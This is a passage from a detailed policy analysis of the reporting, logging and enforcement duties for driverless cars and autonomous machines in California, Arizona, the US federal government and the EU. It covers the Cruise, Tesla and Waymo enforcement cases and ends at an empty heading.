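Companies have a serious argument for some secrecy. A detailed narrative can show competitors how a system reacts to an unusual situation, and a list of software versions shows how quickly a company is fixing its faults. A company that has to report within five days may also get facts wrong, and lawyers and journalists may quote the mistake for years. In 2022 Waymo sued California's DMV to block the release of parts of a permit application, including material on how its cars handle certain emergencies, and a court granted a preliminary injunction.

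Researchers reply that the public shares the road with these systems and must rely on the companies' own claims that they are safe. With the narratives, outsiders can check who hit whom, notice the same failure at two companies, and compare a company's published safety claims with its own reports. This work also helps regulators with limited staff.

The researchers have the better argument about crash reports, though not necessarily about whole permit applications. Saying whether a car was inside its domain takes only a yes or no, and anyone can discover much of a robotaxi's service area by trying to order a ride. NHTSA could replace software version names with codes that stay the same across reports, so researchers could see whether an update helped without learning anything about its design. A narrative may occasionally contain a real trade secret, but bracketing that one sentence would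 protect it. Waymo's practice also suggests that a company can publish ordinary crash narratives without losing its lead.

### California's two regulators

California requires permission in advance. A company needs a permit from the DMV to run driverless cars on public roads, and a robotaxi company needs a second permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. The CPUC also requires a passenger safety plan and regular data on the service. The DMV's new rules of April 2026 do not change these requirements.

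The two regulators can make conflicting decisions. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to expand to a 24-hour commercial service. Within days, Cruise cars had stalled at junctions, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine, and the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The reduction was voluntary because at the time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, not impose a milder penalty.

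Under the 2026 rules, the DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Before deploying an ordinary-sized driverless car, a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each of the first two stages, or 500,000 at each for a heavy lorry. In June, the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, six with permits to test without one, and only one or two with deployment permits.

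The application must describe a safety case covering ordinary faults, dangers that arise without any fault, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operation. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. Covington reports that companies worried these experts might leak their secrets, and that the DMV answered that contracts would require the experts to keep them confidential. The DMV must give public notice before it grants a deployment permit. Certain changes to an approved service, such as operating on different days, require an amended permit and an updated safety case. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the deployment rules, generally requires another 25,000 test miles as well.

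### What California collects

Before April 2026, California's reporting rules were oddly lenient towards the companies with the most cars on the road. Those with testing permits had to report crashes to the DMV, but those with deployment permits did not, although the federal order still applied to them. Now every permit carries reporting duties, which California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out for the industry:

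| Report to the DMV | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Within 5 days or monthly | Within 5 days or monthly | Within 5 days or monthly |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Cars stuck in traffic | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly |

The mileage reports supply the mileage missing from the federal data, so the DMV can work out crash rates. For example, a company that reports 30 crashes and 15 million miles in a quarter has a rate of two crashes per million miles. The first quarterly figures were due by 30 September 2026. The reporting rules do not require the DMV to publish these figures, so researchers may have to request them under the state's public records law.

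California also requires companies to give the DMV the full content of their federal crash reports, which should include any narrative withheld from the public. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 reporting requirements will still apply in California.

California's crash rules would help our pedestrian more than the federal ones. Each deployed car must have a separate recorder that saves at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, in a form that nobody can overwrite, and the company must keep the data for three years. The DMV can demand the car's speed, its braking and steering commands, and camera footage showing which objects the software was tracking. These rules go further than the EU's on both images and retention. But they give the data to the DMV, and an injured person still has to obtain them on her own.

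California has replaced its "disengagement" reports with narrower system-failure reports, which cover malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably. The old reports counted how often a test driver took over or the system switched itself off, and newspapers used them to rank companies. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, stakeholders wanted a measure that left out routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. The change is probably an improvement, because a company could look better under the old count by telling its drivers to intervene less.

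Hard-braking reports address a known weakness of driverless cars, which other drivers often hit from behind. A study cited in the Assembly's paper found that rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, companies must report any braking by a test car that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 m/s, about 7 mph. The report includes what the car's software identified as the reason for braking. Cars operating under a deployment permit are exempt, although they are the ones that carry the public every day.

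The rules for reporting stuck cars have a larger gap. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The DMV used to learn of such events from social media and the news. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, welcomed new requirements to report whether a stuck car obstructed emergency crews or trains. But the rules count a car as stuck only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then continues by itself doesn't count, and the Assembly's paper says that Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips that night. Many of the 1,593 stops might therefore have gone unreported under the new rules.

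The DMV can fill some of these gaps by sending a company a formal request for information about any incident, including one it learned about from a credible public report or an online video. The company must make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time.

Companies have to tell the public much less. They may not advertise a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the legal definition. If the car collects personal information that it doesn't need for safe driving, they must also either tell passengers about it or anonymize it.

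### A ticket without a fine

California has let police issue notices of noncompliance since 1 July 2026 to address cases like the illegal U-turn in San Bruno.

California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how an officer delivers a notice of noncompliance. The officer may first tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it where the car's registration papers are kept or hands it to a company employee at the scene. The company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it urgent because the driving looked dangerous.

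The company is thus responsible for forwarding the notice against it to the DMV. Police must send the DMV their own copy only if they issue the notice without stopping the car. The Assembly's paper points out that after an ordinary traffic stop, it is unclear how police could check that the notice arrived. A company that fails to forward a notice risks losing its permit, but only if the DMV finds out. Requiring police to send a copy every time would solve this with almost no extra work.

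The notice carries no set penalty either. A human driver who keeps running red lights pays fines and eventually loses their licence. The rules don't state how many notices a company can collect before facing consequences. The notice is more useful for getting evidence, because once the DMV has one, it can demand the video, speeds and steering commands behind it. A series of notices for the same manoeuvre would be good grounds for restricting a fleet.

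The DMV has already used its new power to restrict a service without closing it. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones.

### Arizona asks for a statement

Arizona requires little from companies that want to run cars there without a driver. They must submit a plan explaining how police and other emergency crews should deal with the cars, and a written statement that the cars meet certain conditions, such as being able to obey traffic law and reach a safe state if the system fails. Arizona does not require a safety case, a minimum number of test miles or quarterly reports on mileage and stuck cars.

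Arizona is stricter than California in one respect, because its law allows police to cite the company itself for a traffic violation. But the public knows how many driverless cars crash in Arizona mainly because of the federal order. The Assembly's paper lists 435 reported crashes in Arizona, 1,352 in California and 237 in Texas, though without mileage these figures can't show which state's roads are safer. If NHTSA let its order lapse in 2028, California would keep collecting the reports, while Arizona has no equivalent rule.

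This light approach has attracted companies and may have allowed a useful technology to develop sooner. It also means Arizona's officials start with very little information when they have to decide whether a particular fleet is getting worse.

### Could Congress override California?

Federal law already prevents states from setting their own standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers. Covington suggests that this could threaten California's requirements for a two-way voice link and an external sign showing that the system is driving. The safety case requirement is less likely to be overridden for now, because no federal standard covers automated driving as a whole.

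A bill before the House of Representatives, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would change this. It would require manufacturers of automated driving systems to have a safety case and limit what states may demand of those systems. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

One national safety case would spare companies from writing a different one for each state, and would protect people in states like Arizona that require none. Californians would be worse off, though, if NHTSA did not have to read it before the cars went into service. States would probably find it easier to keep their rules about how cars behave in traffic, including the notices of noncompliance, because they have always policed their own roads.

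On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket for guidance on automated driving. Guidance could describe the evidence the agency expects a careful company to have, but, like NHTSA's voluntary safety self-assessments, it would not require any company to hand that evidence over.

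## What must the maker of a robot document and record?

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), determines what most robot makers must document and record. It replaces a 2006 directive that assumed every moving machine had a driver or operator. The EU corrected the start date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, so some older guides give the earlier date.

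The regulation covers warehouse robots, robot arms, forklifts and most other powered machines, but not cars or most household appliances. It applies to each machine when it goes on sale. A robot built in February 2027 must therefore comply even if the maker has sold the same model since 2020, whereas the AI Act exempts new units of an old model. Robots sold before the start date need none of the new records, and many will stay in use for another ten years or more.

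### The technical file and the instructions

The maker must complete a technical file before sale and keep it for ten years. The file contains the risk assessment, the drawings, the test results and the protective measures. The risk assessment must cover hazards from machines working together and from any learning the maker intends the machine to do after sale.

If a machine's safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, "where appropriate", the system's capabilities and limits, and the data, development and testing behind it. This is the nearest the regulation comes to the AI Act's duty on training data. A few general paragraphs might satisfy the regulation's requirement, and the manufacturer doesn't have to examine the data for gaps.

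Authorities can demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance. They don't have to exhaust other tests first, which the AI Act requires. A missing or incomplete file is itself a breach. If the manufacturer fails to correct it, the authority can restrict sales or order a recall without proving that the machine is dangerous.

The instructions go to the buyer and must cover foreseeable misuse, remaining risks and any training operators need. For autonomous mobile machines, they must also describe the travel areas and danger zones. They don't have to state how reliably the machine detects people, so a warehouse manager wouldn't learn from them if a robot missed, for example, one crouching person in fifty.

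### Logs for the authorities

The regulation requires two kinds of log. The first records interventions in the control system and every version of the safety software uploaded after sale, and must be available for five years after the upload. The second records how safety software reached its decisions, and each entry must be kept for one year. This second log is required only for machines designed to work with some autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving". The regulation does not specify what a decision record must contain.

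Both logs are kept "exclusively" to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. The regulation gives an injured worker no right to either log, and a manufacturer could cite the word "exclusively" to resist handing them over. But the machine must be able to identify its installed safety software at all times in an easily accessible form, so a worker may at least be able to find out which version was running.

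The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which machines need the decision record. Most neural networks in machines stop learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a certification company, reads "self-evolving" more broadly than many engineers would expect, and its reading may include these networks.

The preamble supports both the broad reading, which covers frozen networks, and the narrow one, which doesn't. The European Union explains that self-evolving systems need stricter checks because they are opaque and depend on data, and frozen networks share both traits. But the preamble also excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" better, but the broad one better fits the purpose of the rule.

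Official guidance could settle this, although it won't be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved on 5 November 2026 a chapter covering the software log. The chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished a week later, about ten weeks before the regulation starts to apply.

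### Which safety AI needs an outside assessor?

An outside body must always assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The same applies to such systems built into a machine, unless they have already been assessed as separate products.

Devices that detect people, and logic units that control safety functions, are on a second list. Makers may assess these products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need an outside assessment, as the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, noted in its draft minutes from April. At that time the Commission had not yet published its first list of standards under the new regulation. Makers of machines on neither list assess the machines themselves.

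The lists may leave a gap. The regulation defines a safety component as something sold separately. If a forklift maker develops a frozen neural network to detect people and installs it only in its own trucks, the network is arguably neither self-evolving nor a separate product. The maker could therefore assess it without outside help, although a similar detector bought from a supplier would be on the second list.

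An outside body that examines a design may release its evaluation report only with the manufacturer's agreement, except to meet its obligations to the authorities that supervise it.

### A supervisor with few powers

Autonomous mobile machines must, "where relevant", have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor them remotely without watching all the time. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its movements and raise an alert when a dangerous situation is present or imminent. The machine must not operate while the function is inactive.

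The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. Depending on the risk assessment, it must also work inside a guarded zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both.

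### What has no equivalent yet

The table compares the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems with the machinery rules that apply from January 2027.

| AI Act duty | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Risk assessment before sale, including intended learning |
| Examine training data for gaps and bias | No equivalent; at most a description of the data |
| Keep event logs for at least six months | Software log for five years; decision record for one year, for self-evolving machines only |
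| State accuracy in the instructions | No equivalent |
| Enable human oversight | Stop controls; a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines |
| Run a quality management system | Procedures to keep series production compliant, but no full system |
| Monitor performance after sale under a plan | Sample tests and a complaints register, when appropriate or necessary |
| Report serious incidents | No equivalent |

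The most serious gap is that manufacturers have no duty to report incidents. A manufacturer must tell the authorities immediately if it has reason to believe that a machine breaches the regulation and presents a risk. If it believes that the machine complies, it does not have to report anything, even after a robot breaks a worker's arm. EU workplace law requires employers to report accidents to national authorities, so the authority may still hear of the injury, but the employer's report need not explain what the software did.

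The Commission must fill these gaps through the new machinery requirements that are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The forklift that did not see a colleague

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, present the European Trade Union Confederation's case against moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

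The records that would exist depend on when the forklift was sold:

| Record | Sold in 2027 | Sold in late 2028, if the new rules apply to it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and risk assessment | Yes | Yes, probably with more on training data | Authorities |
| Instructions | Yes | Yes, probably with accuracy figures | The employer and its staff |
| Software version | Yes | Yes | Probably anyone with access to the truck |
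| What the detector did | Only if the system counts as self-evolving | Probably, as part of an event log | Authorities; wider access depends on the new rules |
| Incident report | No | No, because nobody was hurt | Nobody |

In 2027, an inspector could learn how the maker had tested the brakes and which software was running, but might find nothing about the moment when the system failed to brake. Even a decision record could be empty if the maker logs only the occasions when the system brakes.

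The 2028 column is uncertain because the new requirements will cover only AI that is high-risk under the AI Act, and that status depends on whether product law requires an outside assessment. A frozen detector that the forklift maker built for its own trucks might therefore fall outside the new rules too. The supervisory function wouldn't apply in either year, because this forklift has a driver.

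The unions are right that workers lack evidence, but the AI Act would not have given this driver the log either. Its incident rules cover serious harm, not near misses. Workers clearly lose the employer's duty under Article 26 to inform them and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. The new machinery rules don't have to include this duty, because it falls on deployers.

Ståhl and Romani also describe a two-year limbo, which is only partly fair because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for all products to August 2028. Leaving machinery where it was would not have protected the forklift driver any sooner. Their better argument is that nobody knows how completely the Commission will copy the safeguards, or whether it will do so on time.

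Manufacturers answer that the Machinery Regulation already makes them responsible for the result. It requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, whether the logic is a neural network or a set of relays. They argue that a second law would add paperwork without making machines safer, and that the burden would fall mostly on small and medium-sized firms, which make up about 98% of companies in the sector. The European Union largely accepted this argument when it moved machinery.

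This is a good argument about who should write the rules, but it doesn't address the unions' point about evidence, because a duty to build a safe brake produces no record of why the brake failed. No detector recognises everyone, and the regulation states that the state of the art may not allow its objectives to be met in full. To show that this failure was a breach, an inspector would need to know what the detector registered and how often it misses people. A short recording triggered by hard braking would help a great deal and cost the maker far less than a second compliance regime.

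### The United States: duties on the employer

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for workplace robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on employers' "general duty" to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards.

These duties fall on employers, not on robot makers. If the forklift had killed the colleague, the employer would have had to tell OSHA within eight hours, or within 24 hours for a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. The manufacturer would not have had to report anything to OSHA, and the employer would not have had to state the software version or save the sensor data. Most employers with more than ten workers must also keep injury logs for five years. Workers and their representatives have a right to see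 those logs, which is more access than the Machinery Regulation gives them. However, the logs describe injuries, not what the machine did.

Voluntary industry standards supply the technical detail. ANSI/A3 R15.06 covers industrial robots and was revised in 2025 to adopt the new international standard, ISO 10218. R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, and B56.5 covers driverless industrial vehicles. OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it, but it can't fine a company merely for ignoring the standard. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. The larger fine is probably less than many companies spend on installing a robot.

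### Surgical robots: a stronger reporting system

Surgical robots are a useful comparison because medical device law, unlike machinery law, requires manufacturers to report harm. Most of these robots are not autonomous in the sense used here, because a surgeon controls the instruments throughout.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most surgical robots as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a searchable database, with patients' details removed.

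EU law requires manufacturers of medical devices to report a death within 10 days and most other serious incidents within 15. The AI Act's duties for medical devices begin in August 2028 and will add requirements on data, logging and oversight. They will add little to incident reporting, because Article 73 requires extra reports for medical devices only when fundamental rights are breached.

### Delivery robots: between two laws

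Delivery robots that travel on pavements are usually too small and slow to fall under the laws on cars. The EU's Machinery Regulation covers road vehicles that need no type approval, but its preamble makes an exception for risks that arise from "circulation on public roads". The regulation would therefore cover the risk of a lid crushing a customer's fingers, but a collision with a blind pedestrian may fall under national traffic law, depending partly on whether a pavement counts as a public road. The preamble doesn't mention delivery robots, so a maker and an authority could dispute whether the exception applies to them.

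In the United States, the rules come mostly from states and cities. Pennsylvania, for example, allows delivery robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. The operator must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and the robot must display its owner's contact details, so an injured pedestrian can find out whom to sue. These rules do much less to ensure that there is a recording of the collision. The federal crash-reporting order is for motor vehicles, so it probably doesn't cover delivery robots on the pavement.

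### Humanoid robots and the problem of stopping

Existing robot standards mostly assume that a robot becomes safe when it stops and loses power. A humanoid that balances on two legs may fall when its power is cut, possibly onto the person who pressed the emergency stop button.

The Machinery Regulation's rules on stopping are awkward for a robot that needs power to hold its position. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its moving parts. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation. A maker could use the exception for operational stops, which allows the power to stay on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped position. That would help during ordinary work, but not when the battery fails.

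In 2025 the international standards body ISO was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, such as humanoids. Harmonised standards are voluntary in the EU, so manufacturers can sell humanoids without one, but they must then show in the technical file how else they met each requirement. An inspector challenging that file will have no agreed test for how a humanoid should fall.

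### How often do robots hurt people?

The best-known count of workplace deaths involving robots is now mostly of historical interest. In *Robot-related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for keywords and found 41 deaths in 26 years, about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

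The census misses few deaths, but a keyword search misses any case in which the description doesn't call the machine a robot. The unions' forklift, for example, might well appear only as a forklift. The data also end before mobile robots spread rapidly in warehouses.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related Injuries in the Workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly to legs and feet. The data largely exclude employers in states that run their own safety programmes. OSHA estimated in 2016 that employers might be failing to report half or more of all severe injuries. If that holds for robots, the true number of accidents in the states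 covered would be above 150.

Neither study can give an injury rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people worked near robots. The number of robots has also grown a great deal, so injuries could rise even if the risk per robot fell. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024.

More recently, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robots were associated with about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones, probably because they take over heavy and dangerous tasks and leave people with faster, more repetitive work. A log of collisions would not include injuries from repetitive work. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the warehouses may explain part of the result.

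The standard study of robotic surgery is also old. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including reports of 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 the rate of reported deaths and injuries was roughly steady, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. A report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm, since some patients would have died in conventional surgery too.

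Even with a legal duty to report and a public database, regulators can miss serious injuries that journalists and lawyers already know about. Cooper and colleagues (2013), in *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications*, checked press and court records against the FDA's database and found eight cases that had reached the agency late, inaccurately or not at all. Those eight cases can't show how many others are missing.

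The Machinery Regulation requires EU member states to send the Commission accident data only once every five years. The data cover the categories of machine listed for stricter assessment, which include self-evolving safety systems. The first round was due in July 2025, before the regulation applied to any machine on sale, and the next is due in July 2030.

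## What happened when regulators tried to enforce the duties?

Nearly all the public evidence about enforcement comes from the United States. Regulators there suspended Cruise's driverless taxis after a crash that the company did not fully describe, spent more than a year asking Tesla why its crash reports were late, and barred Waymo from California's freeways.

### Cruise and the incomplete crash report

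At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It had not detected that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), it travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph before it stopped again, with the woman still under it.

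The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) released the firm's report. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, including some who were due to brief officials that day. The firm concluded that the staff had planned to rely on a 45-second video to inform regulators. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and in three of the meetings poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with press stories that blamed their car for the first impact.

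The DMV gave a harsher account. Its officials reported that the video they saw ended at the first stop, and that they learned of the rest only from another government agency. They asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not determine from its forensic review which version Cruise had shown them. According to Cruise employees, the city's police, fire and transport departments had watched the full video on 3 October, so they probably knew for days what the DMV did not. A duty to hand over the file on the first day would have prevented the dispute over what Cruise had shown the DMV.

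NHTSA had a stronger legal position, because its order required a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of both its first report and the one it submitted ten days after the crash. Yet Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video. Sending it did not excuse the incomplete report, and it shouldn't have, because a regulator cannot watch every video to check whether the written report is true.

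On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the second movement. Cruise could request a hearing, but doing so would not pause the suspension. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported. It also replaced its leadership and cut about a quarter of its workforce, according to Fortune (2024).

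The fines came much later. In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had offered $75,000, and the commission had told it to explain why it should not pay more. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms within three years.

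The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Quinn Emanuel had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and its clients were the companies under suspicion. The CPUC relied on the firm's report and declined the city transport agency's request for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024). This saved time but left the commission dependent on an account that Cruise had paid for.

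NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage, fleet size, software updates, traffic citations and observed violations of traffic law for at least two years. This is much of what the federal crash-reporting order lacks. But Cruise soon had no driverless taxis to report on, because General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, about ten weeks after the settlement. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

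### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an "audit query" into Tesla, an inquiry into whether a company is meeting its legal duties rather than whether its cars have a defect (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company learning of them. NHTSA (2025) noted that many came in a single batch and others one by one. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

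The inquiry mainly concerns driver assistance, but the same order covers driverless cars. Tesla's delays also affect the national figures more than any other company's would. Tesla accounted for 2,308 of the roughly 2,600 driver-assistance crashes that manufacturers had reported by then, according to Heise's *US authority investigates*, partly because it has the most such cars on American roads.

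In October 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a list of more than 100 suspect reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asks when Tesla first received notice of each crash and when its reporting systems broke down. The request also asks what employees did to find the crashes that Tesla discovered through an internal review of its data, and when the first employee was notified of them. It also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA knew about from a newspaper article.

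Whether Tesla had notice could decide the case, because notice starts the deadline and companies don't have to look for crashes. If a faulty part in the car never sent the data, Tesla could argue that it had no notice and that its report was on time. If the data had reached Tesla's servers but nobody had processed them, NHTSA could reply that the company had notice even though no employee had read them. Tesla's explanation is embarrassing, but it might be a good defence. Rewarding a company for not knowing about its own crashes is a serious flaw in the order, and NHTSA could fix it by setting a deadline for companies to check data they already hold.

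Tesla sent its initial response on the due date, 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity" because they would reveal how its cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents. Some of that may well be commercially sensitive, but the public has a strong interest in knowing how Tesla finds the crashes it must report, because the reliability of the published figures depends on it.

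NHTSA appears to have announced neither a finding nor a penalty by early December 2026, more than 15 months after it opened the inquiry. That doesn't show that Tesla complied or that NHTSA has given up. Such investigations are slow, partly because companies need time to answer. In a separate Tesla inquiry, NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for part of an answer from January to April, and in another, NHTSA (2026) gave the company six more weeks. Each extension may have been reasonable, but the cars stay on the road while NHTSA waits for answers.

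### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a media report showed a Waymo car failing to stay stopped for one. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as what prompted the investigation.

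BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that in November the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 times Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses. A recording of one incident showed the car passing moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus. By January the district knew of 20 incidents that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

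Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which the cars would stop or begin to stop for a school bus, then set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, a month after the investigation opened and about three weeks before filing the recall report on 10 December.

NHTSA estimated at the start that the investigation covered 2,000 vehicles, about a third fewer than Waymo later recalled. The fleet may have grown in between, but the gap shows how little the regulator knows about these fleets when companies don't have to report their size.

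The crash-reporting order could not have revealed this problem early because it covers only crashes. A company does not have to report a car that drives past a stopped bus and narrowly misses a child. At the federal level, the relevant duty was the general one to remedy safety defects, which applies to every manufacturer and has no special rules for driverless cars.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with roadworks began several months before the ban. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding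 other freeway hazards.

The DMV imposed restrictions after the May incidents, and Waymo took corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo later returned to the freeways, and at least eight similar incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to the federal recall report cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November a Waymo car also tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and a video of it spread widely online.

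On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all California freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, which posed an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets, though the order did not apply there. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Driving on city streets was unaffected. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs the traffic. The recalls covered 4,488 cars, and one of the recalls still had no remedy at the end of the month, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

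Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but sources disagree on whether the last incidents came before or after the update. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incursion by three cars to 5 November. Wilkins, relying on the recall report, dates an incursion by three cars to a few days after the update. If Wilkins is right, the update failed within days. On either account, the June recall had not solved the problem.

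Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, which is a fair point in its defence. The DMV would have had a better-documented case if it had waited for an injury, but it was right to act sooner because roadworkers have little protection against a car travelling at freeway speed.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Main duty | How the problem came to light | Time to a sanction or remedy | Result so far |
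|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Describe the crash fully; give truthful safety information | Another agency told the DMV; NHTSA watched the video | 22 days to the suspension; 8 to 13 months to the penalties | Permits suspended; about $2.1 million in penalties |
| Tesla | Report crashes within one or five days | Late dates on Tesla's own reports; a newspaper for one crash | No known sanction after 15 months | Inquiry apparently still open |
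| Waymo, school buses | Remedy a safety defect | A media report, then a school district's list | 31 days from the start of the inquiry to the completed update | 3,067 cars recalled |
| Waymo, freeways | Remedy a safety defect; operate safely under a permit | At least one incident involved police and an online video | Almost six months from the May incidents to the ban | Banned from California freeways; 4,488 cars recalled |

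### What the regulators can do

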